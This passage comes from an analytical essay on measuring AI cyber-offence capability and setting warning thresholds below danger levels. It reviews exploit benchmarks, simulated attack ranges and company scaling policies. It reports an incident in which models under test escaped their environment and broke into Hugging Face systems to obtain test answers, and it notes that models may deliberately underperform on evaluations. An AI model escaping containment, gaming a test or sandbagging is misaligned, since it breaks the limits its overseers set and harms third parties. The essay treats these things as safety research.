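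Anthropic also scores models on a five-tier scale of how badly they can make programs fail. Tier 1 is a basic crash, and tier 5 is complete control over what the program does next. Each model gets one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects.

| Worst failure caused | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (each) | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | about 250–275 | 595 |
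| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Minor crashes a little more than doubled, while cases of complete control rose from zero to ten. That is only 0.14% of 7,000 attempts, but someone who can run all the attempts and keep the successes does not need a high success rate.

### Two harder tests

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure its ability. Two academic tests filled this gap within weeks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

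ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It divides exploit writing into 16 capabilities and checks each one automatically, with V8's sandbox switched on. Every model could trigger the flaws. Only Opus 4.6 and models released after it got any further inside the sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it. Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, though one did on 2 of the 41 with a proprietary harness.

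On the highest tier alone, scores would appear to jump from zero to half the test. The lower tiers show an intermediate stage that Opus 4.6 had reached and earlier models had not. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score by September, so a test that had been too hard for all but one model became too easy within five months.

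ExploitGym is broader, with 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other software. Models get two hours for each flaw, with several standard defences switched off.

| Model | Successful exploits | Share of 898 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% |

There is a tenfold leap between Anthropic's two models, but OpenAI's models fill in most of the gap. Whether the change looks like a jump or a steep slope therefore depends partly on whose models one follows. The ExploitGym paper, quoted in Willison's (2026) *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, also notes that Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6. A developer that tested only its own latest public model could have concluded that progress had stalled.

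*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) measured crashes and full exploits in the same experiment. Models received recent security patches for Firefox and Windows and had to identify the flaw each patch fixed, then exploit it on an unpatched system.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Crash Firefox's script engine (18 patches) | 11 | 14 |
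| Turn the crash into a working exploit | 2 | 8 |
| Crash Windows (21 patches) | 15 | 18 |
| Take full control of Windows | 0 | 8 |

Opus 4.8 is a public model that came out after Mythos Preview but is weaker. It was not far behind at causing crashes, and in several Windows trials it built most of the parts of an exploit but could not combine them. It is a real example of system B from the discussion of partial credit, which passes the early stages and fails the last one.

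In March, Opus 4.6's two Firefox exploits cost about $2,000 each and targeted a browser without its main defences. By June, about the same amount paid for each of Mythos Preview's eight Windows exploits, which gave full control of an unpatched machine.

### Thirty-two steps again

The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising attacks. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI had tested an early version of the model, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports the results for the later version that Anthropic gave to its partners.

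| Model | Mean steps completed | Complete attacks | Completion rate if all steps were equally reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | not given | 6 of 10 | – |

The last column uses a formula that assumes every step is equally reliable and a run ends at its first failure. A mean of 16 steps corresponds to 95.3% reliability per step, and a mean of 22 corresponds to 97.6%. In both cases, the formula predicts more complete attacks than occurred.

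Ten runs are too few to reject either prediction on its own. A model with a true completion rate of 22% would fail all ten runs about 9% of the time, and one with a rate of 46% would complete three or fewer about a quarter of the time. Taken together, the predictions look doubtful, because the formula implies nearly seven completions in the 20 runs, and the chance of three or fewer is about 5% if the formula is right.

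The averages also suggest where the models got stuck. The ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three complete attacks account for 96 of those. The seven failed runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's 16, so most of the improvement in the mean came from the three runs that finished. Under the formula, failed runs would have averaged between 13 and 14 steps.

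A hard stretch in the middle of the attack would produce this pattern. Suppose every run reaches about step 18 and then meets an obstacle, and any run that passes it finishes the attack. A model that passes the obstacle 30% of the time would average 22 steps and complete three attacks in ten, while one that never passes it would stop at about step 18. Other explanations could fit the two averages equally well, but the least likely is that all the steps are equally hard.

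TechInformed describes another range that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, with later checkpoints that take longer and need more specialist knowledge. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, completed the attack at least once but reached only step 17 on average, while leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. Opus 4.6 had an average similar to Kimi K3's on The Last Ones but never finished it.

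The difference between no completions and three could be luck. If the two models were equally good, all three successes would go to Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The later version's six successes are much stronger evidence, since the same calculation gives a chance of about one in 200. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, while the early version had failed every time.

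AISI warned that both ranges were easier than real networks. They had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off an alarm. This amounts to setting the chance of detection to zero in the formula for an attacker who risks arrest, so a failed attempt uses up only time and computing.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weakness for models to find, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems but gave them no advice on how to do it.

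AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished (an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short), and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

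These series are short, but they leave little doubt that the two later models usually succeed. Twelve successes in a row imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%, and eleven imply at least 76%.

Such a change is hard to explain by equal improvement at every step. If Sol's true chance of success was 10%, its failure rate at each step would have had to halve slightly more than three times in one generation to reach Astra's level. It seems more likely that Astra gained one skill that Sol lacked. AISI describes both Astra models as forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen any model do in its ranges before.

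The result has several limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same help. The network had automatic protection software but no security staff, and AISI had disabled one standard Windows defence for technical reasons. A set-up mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into an outer machine. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) likens their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold, although the models had no passwords.

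The mistake weakens the claim that Astra can break into a well-defended company from outside. It weakens the comparison with Sol less, because Sol presumably had the same unintended advantage and still failed. Sol's failure is not conclusive, though, because AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions.

Some coverage compared the five months AISI spent building the range with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took a little over five hours. As Thesis9 points out, this compares building a network with attacking one. AISI has not published a figure for how long human experts would need to complete the attack.

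### Sol and Astra on real software

Results from a single cyber range can make the progress of one model generation look complete. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, ran Sol and GPT-6 Astra on a much wider set of tasks. It used its FrontierCyber test, which has current commercial software and devices with no planted flaws, along with the complete scenarios of CyScenarioBench and a set of single tasks. The figures come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

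| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Complete scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Single tasks: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Sol solved 34 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges and Astra solved 86, about two and a half times as many. That is a large gain for one generation, but far less abrupt than going from never solving Zero Energy to always solving it. METR's time horizons showed the same contrast between a broad mixture of tasks and a single task.

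Scores on single tasks were already near perfect, while success on complete scenarios more than doubled, from 27% to 59%. If each scenario were a chain of equally reliable steps, that rise would require cutting the failure rate at each step by about 60%. An improvement of that size would barely show in the single-task scores.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had described this profile before Astra's results. Sol solved all 22 single tasks at least once, but Irregular judged it unreliable at carrying out whole operations. It also solved 7 of 11 complete scenarios at least once, so it could sometimes do everything a scenario required, even though it never solved the other four.

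Sol's success rates were 14%, 15% and 17% on the easy, medium and hard challenges, even though Irregular had graded the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be. Experts evidently could not tell which challenges would be hard for Sol. The same problem affects any forecast that assumes a model will master tasks in the order people expect.

Performance at evading detection barely improved, and this may be the next bottleneck. An attacker who had to evade a defence three times, with an independent 52% chance each time, would succeed about one time in seven. Zero Energy had no security staff watching, so it could not show this weakness. Irregular concludes that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's result, because good security practice on a small simulated network is a lower standard than the elite challenges.

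### Was progress smooth?

If the underlying ability itself jumped in 2026, the tests support a stronger and more worrying claim than the one in step 2.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber tests into one index and compares new models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). So part of the change was a real acceleration, not an effect of all-or-nothing scoring.

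In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

A seven-month lead is small compared with the ten years or more that AI Impacts counts as a rare discontinuity, but it can still have a large effect on a difficult task. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, seven extra months of progress would make a model's time horizon about 2.8 times as long. On a single task with a constant risk of failure, that would raise a success rate of 0.5% to about 15%. Two more months of ordinary progress, roughly the time between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, would raise it to about 25%.

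This calculation is rough, because Epoch AI's index does not measure time horizons and the 0.5% depends on a guess about the number of attempts. But it suggests that a moderate acceleration, together with a task that needs many things to go right, could explain a good part of the increase from two Firefox exploits to 181. Neither would have been enough alone. Without the extra seven months, the same calculation gives a success rate of only about 2%.

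One of Anthropic's tests shows a smoother path. It measures how much simulated money a model could steal by exploiting faulty smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues found that the total had doubled every 1.1 months for models before Claude Opus 4.5 and every 0.7 months since then. The trend became steeper before Mythos Preview appeared. But the test has only 12 contracts, and a few very valuable ones account for much of the total.

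Several of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were also too easy. Both models scored close to the maximum, so they looked equally good. Some evaluators had tested the early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found a clear gap only when it used harder tests on the later version.

### What the sceptics got right

Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated, and their best evidence is about how well Mythos Preview finds flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools to check their code. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools.

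In April, 21 other organisations together disclosed 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, and in May they disclosed 262% more. Anthropic had just launched Project Glasswing, which offered partners up to $100 million in model use to secure important software. Epoch AI notes that heavy spending on an older model might have uncovered many of the same flaws.

Earlier models had the skill to find some of them. Opus 4.6 had found its 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, and the security company AISLE says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. XBOW, another security company, found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, but that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time was often as good or better, and cheaper.

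None of this shows that the advance in writing exploits was an illusion. When a model searches for flaws, each one it finds is worth something on its own, and many copies can search at once, so more money or slightly more skill brings slightly more flaws. Most parts of an exploit, however, are worth little until they work together. The sceptics were mostly discussing finding flaws, while Anthropic's most dramatic figures came from writing exploits.

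The curl result also depends on what Mythos Preview is compared with. Other AI tools had already removed the easier flaws from curl. An organisation that had never used such tools would have gained much more from the same model.

### How much warning there was

Anthropic published an explicit warning on 6 March, a month before it announced Mythos Preview. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that, given the rate of progress, models were unlikely to stay weak at exploitation for very long. They urged software developers to use the time they had.

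The warning was correct, but nobody could have predicted a date from the scores then available. Two successes in 400 attempts are compatible with any true rate from about 0.06% to 1.8%, a thirtyfold range that is too wide to fit a reliable trend. Anthropic may also have had better evidence. Its April article describes a month of work with Mythos Preview, so testing began at about the time the warning appeared.

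A finer score could have helped. Opus 4.6 was the first model to get beyond triggering a flaw on ExploitBench, which would have been a useful sign in February, but the test did not exist yet. The partly built Windows exploits from Opus 4.8 are the kind of evidence a tester should look for, but that model was tested two months after Mythos Preview was announced. Both examples show that partial success can reveal an approaching ability, but they don't show that anyone used it to predict Mythos Preview's.

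There was more public evidence before Zero Energy. Irregular had found that Sol did well on single tasks but was erratic on whole operations, and by August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra would reach the highest cyber danger level in its own framework. Even so, the specialists who built the range misjudged the timing. AISI's chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

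Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, in an accident in July, models OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed test environment and broke into some of the systems that run Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Willison says the model broke in to get the answers to the test it was taking. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that it had not intended to release and was running without the safeguards used in its products.

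In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry asks whether people should have anticipated the attack. Expert assessments and cyber tests had led Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack, but that did not amount to predicting that one would do so during a test. OpenAI's precautions failed even though the evidence about capability was public. The prototype's role also shows a limit of outside testing, which usually covers models that companies have released or are about to release.

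The incident partly answers the complaint that cyber ranges are unrealistic, because Hugging Face was a real company with real defences. The company noticed the intrusion and disclosed it before OpenAI had identified its own models as the cause. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most of the similar accidents that summer, models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Such accidents are poor evidence that models can defeat strong defences, though an attacker who finds an exposed password does not need to defeat them.

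### Attacks outside the tests

According to step 3, people who want to cause harm ignore a system until it beats their alternatives. In late September, more than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks. An observer who judged the danger by harmful use would have seen little reason for concern.

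Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The speed, scale and cost of the attacks changed, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC said the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

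These attackers seem to have crossed a usability threshold much as customers of transcription services did, when an adequate system became far cheaper than the alternative. The timing fits step 3, but it is weak evidence of a sudden switch, because it is based on reported incidents and the NCSC was already looking for AI's involvement. The attackers did not need the expert-level abilities measured on ExploitBench and Zero Energy. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview and OpenAI had put safeguards on Astra, so the quiet months before September may reflect who could use the best models as well as what those models could do.

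## How far below the danger level a warning should sit

In the 2026 cyber tests, partial success showed that an ability was approaching but not when it would arrive. A developer who needs months to respond therefore needs a warning threshold below the danger level, at which it starts preparing. The right gap between the two depends mostly on how fast models improve and how long people take to respond.

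### Working back from the danger threshold

Let D be the danger threshold, expressed as a time horizon, and T the time the horizon takes to double. Δ is the interval between tests, and L is the time the developer needs to respond. m is the factor by which a model's true horizon may exceed the measured one because of measurement error or weak elicitation.

In the worst case, a model passes the warning threshold the day after a test. The developer finds out Δ months later and finishes responding L months after that. By then the horizon has doubled (Δ + L)/T times, so it must have started no higher than D/2^((Δ+L)/T) to stay below D. The test may also show only 1/m of the true horizon. The warning threshold, as measured, is therefore

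W = D / (2^((Δ+L)/T) · m).

Suppose D is 40 hours, T is 4 months, Δ is 2 months, L is 4 months and m is 2. W is then 40/(2.83 × 2), or about 7 hours. These inputs are invented, and 40 hours is not a proposed danger level, since the best models already finish some software tasks of about that length.

| Change to the example | Warning threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1 hours |
| Horizon doubles every 2 months | 2.5 hours |
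| One jump of 7 months' extra progress | 2.1 hours |
| Tests every 6 months | 3.5 hours |
| Response takes 12 months | 1.8 hours |
| True horizon up to 4 times the measured one | 3.5 hours |

The jump in the third row is about as large as the lead over the trend that Epoch AI estimated for Claude Mythos Preview.

In months, the same margin is Δ + L + T·log₂m. That is 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 months in the original example, and the jump raises it to 17.

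L depends on the response. A company might restrict access to its own model within a month, so the warning threshold could be about 12 hours. Getting software makers and their customers to fix vulnerable programs might take a year, so the threshold would have to be 1.8 hours. One danger threshold can therefore need two warning thresholds. The slower response matters because a company cannot restrict models that anyone can download. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that one such model, GLM 5.3, built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each.

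Δ is often longer than the testing schedule suggests. METR says that it takes at least one to two weeks to measure one model's time horizon, and that it skips some releases. Models can also improve between releases, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports for Mythos Preview, so a developer who tests each named model only once could miss a large gain.

### How wrong a measurement can be

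A value of 2 for m is probably too low for the most capable models. METR (2026) added longer tasks to its test in January, which cut the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. A few weeks later, the upper limit for Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, 5.5 times the central estimate. AISI could not set a firm upper limit for Mythos Preview because the model completed all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks on every attempt.

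Weak elicitation can add at least as much. In AISI's tests, a larger token budget lengthened the best models' cyber horizons about sevenfold, and setting m to 7 lowers the invented warning threshold to 2 hours. Estimates built from milestones also need correcting because they tend to be too low.

Some of this error cancels out if the developer sets D using the same test, tools and budget. But D usually describes what an attacker could do in the real world, with better tools and as much computing power as they can afford.

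The doubling time needs less correction than the level. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, counting failed human attempts raised the estimated horizons by 28–47% but hardly changed the doubling time. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time as well as the level.

The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard, but Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. If D were one hour, W in the example would be about 11 minutes, in the middle of that range. A small improvement could then carry a model most of the way to the danger threshold, and the developer would have less time than the formula predicts.

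### Which pace to assume

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of growth curve to early results on four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: a general index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests.

Two straight lines described the results best, one for models trained to reason before answering and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

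The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The evidence of acceleration comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and may not apply to other work. There is no comparable trend for laboratory biology.

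Estimates of the doubling time are fairly close. For the period since late 2024, AISI estimated 4.2 months from METR's software results and 4.7 months for cyber tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* covers June 2023 to February 2026 and gives 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. Four months would therefore have been a reasonable assumption at the start of 2026.

It now looks too slow, since the doubling time on METR's newest tasks is roughly 3.6 months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests an even faster pace. Its main finding, as summarised by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of 4 months would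 fall to 2. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Experts have also underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon of any model was about 5 hours, Cotra predicted that the longest at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The next month, Opus 4.6 had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours. It was released two and a half months after the previous record holder, which would imply a doubling every two months, though the measurement was too noisy to establish that rate.

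The pace could also keep rising. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) considers what would happen if AI systems sped up AI research and the gains compounded. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the original warning threshold, which assumes a short margin, would fall only from 7.1 to 6.8 hours. With a 12-month response, the threshold would fall from 1.8 to 1.2 hours, so compounding matters more for developers who respond slowly.

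For programming and cyber attacks, a developer could reasonably assume a doubling time of two to three months. But adding every other precaution quickly makes the warning level impractically low. With a doubling time of 2 months, m at 7 and a jump as large as the one in the table, W would be about 13 minutes, well below the 59-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

### What to measure

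The formula works for any score that grows at a steady rate, but many dangerous tasks have no such score. For those tasks, a tester has to choose an indicator that rises before end-to-end success does.

In an invented example, a task has ten steps, nine ordinary and one hard. Four successive models pass each ordinary step 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5% of the time, and the hard step 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% of the time. An easier version of the task has a simpler form of the hard step, which the models pass 10%, 50%, 80% and 95% of the time.

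| Model | Average over the ten steps | Hard step | Easier version | Whole task | At least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 2 | 81% | 1% | 19% | 0.4% | 32% |
| 3 | 87% | 10% | 50% | 6% | over 99% |
| 4 | 93% | 50% | 76% | 40% | virtually certain |

Someone who runs the whole task ten times on each model would probably see no success until model 4, since even model 3 has a 52% chance of failing all ten runs. By then, an attacker who can retry in private would have had a dangerous tool for a full model generation.

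The average gives the earliest signal, but it is the least useful measure because it would rise about as much if the hard step stayed impossible. It is already high for model 1 and rises by six to nine points with each subsequent model, without showing when the models change from harmless to dangerous.

Success within 100 tries comes closest to measuring what a patient attacker could do. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on AISI's hardened network cost $429. At that price, 100 runs would cost about $43,000, which a large developer can easily afford. This indicator works only where a computer can recognise a success, and it gives little advance warning to a developer worried about attackers who retry.

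Testing the hard step alone detects the change sooner for the same number of runs. A hundred attempts at that step would reveal model 2's ability 63% of the time, compared with 32% for a hundred at the whole task. But the tester must know which step is the bottleneck, and experts have often misjudged what will be hard for models.

Scores on the easier version rise clearly at model 2, two generations before ten full runs would reliably reveal anything. This works only if the easier version keeps some form of the hard step. Without that step, scores would improve steadily even for models that could never finish the real task. A sensible approach would use the hard step and an easier version for early warning, repeated full runs for confirmation, and the average only as background.

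*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, by researchers at the company Pattern Labs, recommends tests both at the danger threshold and within a margin below it. It also lists three properties that a capability threshold should have:

1. It should be reasonably convenient to measure.
2. It should correspond closely to the threat, so that there is a reason to think that passing it makes harm more likely.
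3. It should be easy to resolve, meaning that experts who see the results will agree on whether the model has passed it.

The Pattern Labs researchers put most weight on the third property, and want experts to disagree while designing the test rather than after seeing the score. An average over many steps satisfies the first and third properties but often fails the second. Every warning threshold is somewhat weak on the second, because a model that crosses the threshold is not yet dangerous. The developer has to justify the threshold by stating the assumed pace, response time and measurement error in advance.

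One example is a model that succeeds 10% of the time at writing code that spreads through a network and does damage. A warning threshold at 1% would take many runs to check, since a tester needs 299 failures in a row to rule out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence. An easier version of the task would usually give the same advance warning with far fewer runs.

### How tests miss a crossing

A warning threshold is useful only if the tests show that a model has passed it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, calculate how often they would fail to. Their model places every test on a single scale of danger. A system always fails tests above its true level, so there are no false alarms, but it may also fail tests below that level. Evaluators take the highest level that any test has shown as their estimate. If the tests have a constant sensitivity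 k, the chance that a crossing is still undetected once the system has climbed a distance x past the threshold is

e^(−k·x).

In the example, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and rises by one unit per time step. Strong tests detect the crossing after half a step on average. Tests a quarter as sensitive take 1.5 steps and miss it altogether just under 10% of the time.

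The results are much worse if tests become sparse above level 6, perhaps because nobody has funded harder ones. The weak tests then miss the crossing 40% of the time and the strong ones about 10%. If the threshold is also above level 6, both miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

In the same model, weaker tests need a larger safety margin. Sensitivities of 2 per unit for strong tests and 0.5 for weak ones reproduce the paper's results. If a developer set the warning threshold at 3 and the danger threshold at 5, the strong tests would give a warning before the system reached 5 in 98% of cases, and the weak tests in only 63%. To match the strong tests, the weak ones would need a margin of 8 units, which is more than the distance from the danger threshold to the bottom of the scale.

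Bova and colleagues discuss several things that could delay the detection of dangerous capabilities. Competition leaves companies less time and money for testing, and models may deliberately underperform on tests. Danger may also rise slowly at first and then suddenly as general ability improves, so extrapolating from past tests would underestimate it. Developers may report only the risks that remain after safeguards are applied, which hides what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

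The main advice is to divide a fixed budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. If evaluators fund only the first kind, they increasingly underestimate the danger as models improve. If they fund only tests at a distant danger threshold, they see no upward trend, so they may cut the budget. Building the tests late costs more, because evaluators must work faster and know less about the trend.

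The model leaves out a lot, and Bova and colleagues did not fit it to any real set of evaluations. Its first assumption, that testers can put their tests in order, is doubtful in practice. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Irregular's easy, medium and hard hacking challenges, so a tester could not have inferred its level from the hardest grade it passed. The advice to spread the budget still seems sound, and uncertainty about the order is another reason to follow it.

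### False alarms

Suppose a test result leaves a probability p that a model is dangerous. Acting against a harmless model costs C_false, in delay and lost use, while failing to act against a dangerous one costs C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice on average when p·C_miss is greater than (1 − p)·C_false, which means when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If an unnecessary restriction costs $100 million and a missed danger costs $9.9 billion (both figures are invented), the developer should restrict the model once p exceeds 1%. For the same danger, $1 million of extra testing would be justified once p exceeds about 0.01%, but a $5 billion halt to development only once p exceeds about 34%.

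The rule assumes that acting prevents all the harm. If a restriction would prevent only half, only half of C_miss counts and the 1% becomes 2%. The rule also weighs all losses equally, no matter who bears them. A company that counted only its own losses would wait too long, because it bears most of the losses from a false alarm while most of the harm from a missed danger falls on the public.

A very low warning threshold makes false alarms more common. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and the alarm goes off for 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones. A model that sets off the alarm then has a 25% chance of being dangerous, and one that does not has a 1.6% chance. If the developer lowers the threshold until every model sets off the alarm, the test catches every dangerous model, but it no longer helps anyone decide, because each model still has the same 10% chance of being dangerous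 as before the test.

An alarm that is always on also wears out people's patience. The 17-month margin in the earlier example allows for a jump and a measurement that is too low by half. If neither problem arises, the alarm goes off 17 months before the danger, when six would have been enough. Companies could release several harmless models in the meantime. Bova and colleagues warn that people under deadline pressure tend to dismiss early warnings as false positives and look for evidence to justify doing so. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* similarly warns that overly strict tests hold back useful models and may erode the trust evaluators need when a real risk appears.

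Adding a second warning threshold reduces this problem. In the original example, a measured horizon of 7 hours could trigger only preparations, such as monthly tests, better elicitation and safeguards ready to switch on. If these preparations cut Δ and L to one month each and m to 1.5, the threshold for restricting the model would rise to about 19 hours. With a doubling time of 4 months, the measured horizon would take nearly six months to grow from 7 to 19 hours, and users would lose nothing during that time.

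Critics of early thresholds can still object that the measurements exaggerate what models can do. Naam, who found the 33-fold gap between extrapolated horizons and OpenAI's internal figure, also reports that the internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts. If a dangerous task were as messy as OpenAI's own research, the danger would be about five doublings further away because of the gap, or 20 months at the original pace. A threshold based on the test would then restrict useful systems more than a year too early.

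This objection is more persuasive for biology, where feedback is slow and ambiguous, than for cyber attacks, where an attacker can usually check results the same way the tests do. Even for cyber attacks, AISI says its trend does not show how well these abilities would work against defended systems. The decision rule accounts for such doubts by using a lower p when the evidence of danger is weaker. If p is 0.5%, the developer in the example should pay for more tests but leave the model available.

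## How companies and governments set their thresholds, and how these held up

Anthropic started with a numerical safety margin and gave it up after about a year. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company planned to test its models each time their effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so doubling training efficiency counts as doubling the compute. The tests were supposed to include a buffer, so that any model that passed would still be below the danger threshold with six times as much effective compute.

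A model that only just passed could therefore grow fourfold before the next test, and another 1.5-fold increase, making sixfold in total, would take it to the danger threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, uses ninefold growth a year to illustrate ordinary progress. At that pace, fourfold growth takes 7.6 months and sixfold growth takes 9.8, which leaves about two months to respond. If progress were twice as fast, it would leave about one month.

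In a public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not make confident predictions. It thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions later. One round of tests had also finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation.

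In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the danger thresholds to keep its existing safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in 2025 worded this as "sufficiently far away". Anthropic still tested at every fourfold increase, but it let six months of post-training improvements accumulate between tests, instead of three, because short deadlines had led to rushed tests. With a doubling time of four months, the longer interval is worthwhile only if better testing cuts the possible underestimate by a factor of about 1.7.

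Google DeepMind also began by testing at fixed intervals. Its 2024 framework aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, with "early warning evaluations" designed to leave a buffer. In 2025 it replaced the sixfold rule with regular testing and an alert threshold, which flags a model that might reach the danger threshold before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks that year. The alert worked as intended, because the company began testing more often and sped up work on safeguards even though it concluded that the model had not reached the danger threshold.

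### Three policies compared

The table uses the biology thresholds as examples, because all three companies have one.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
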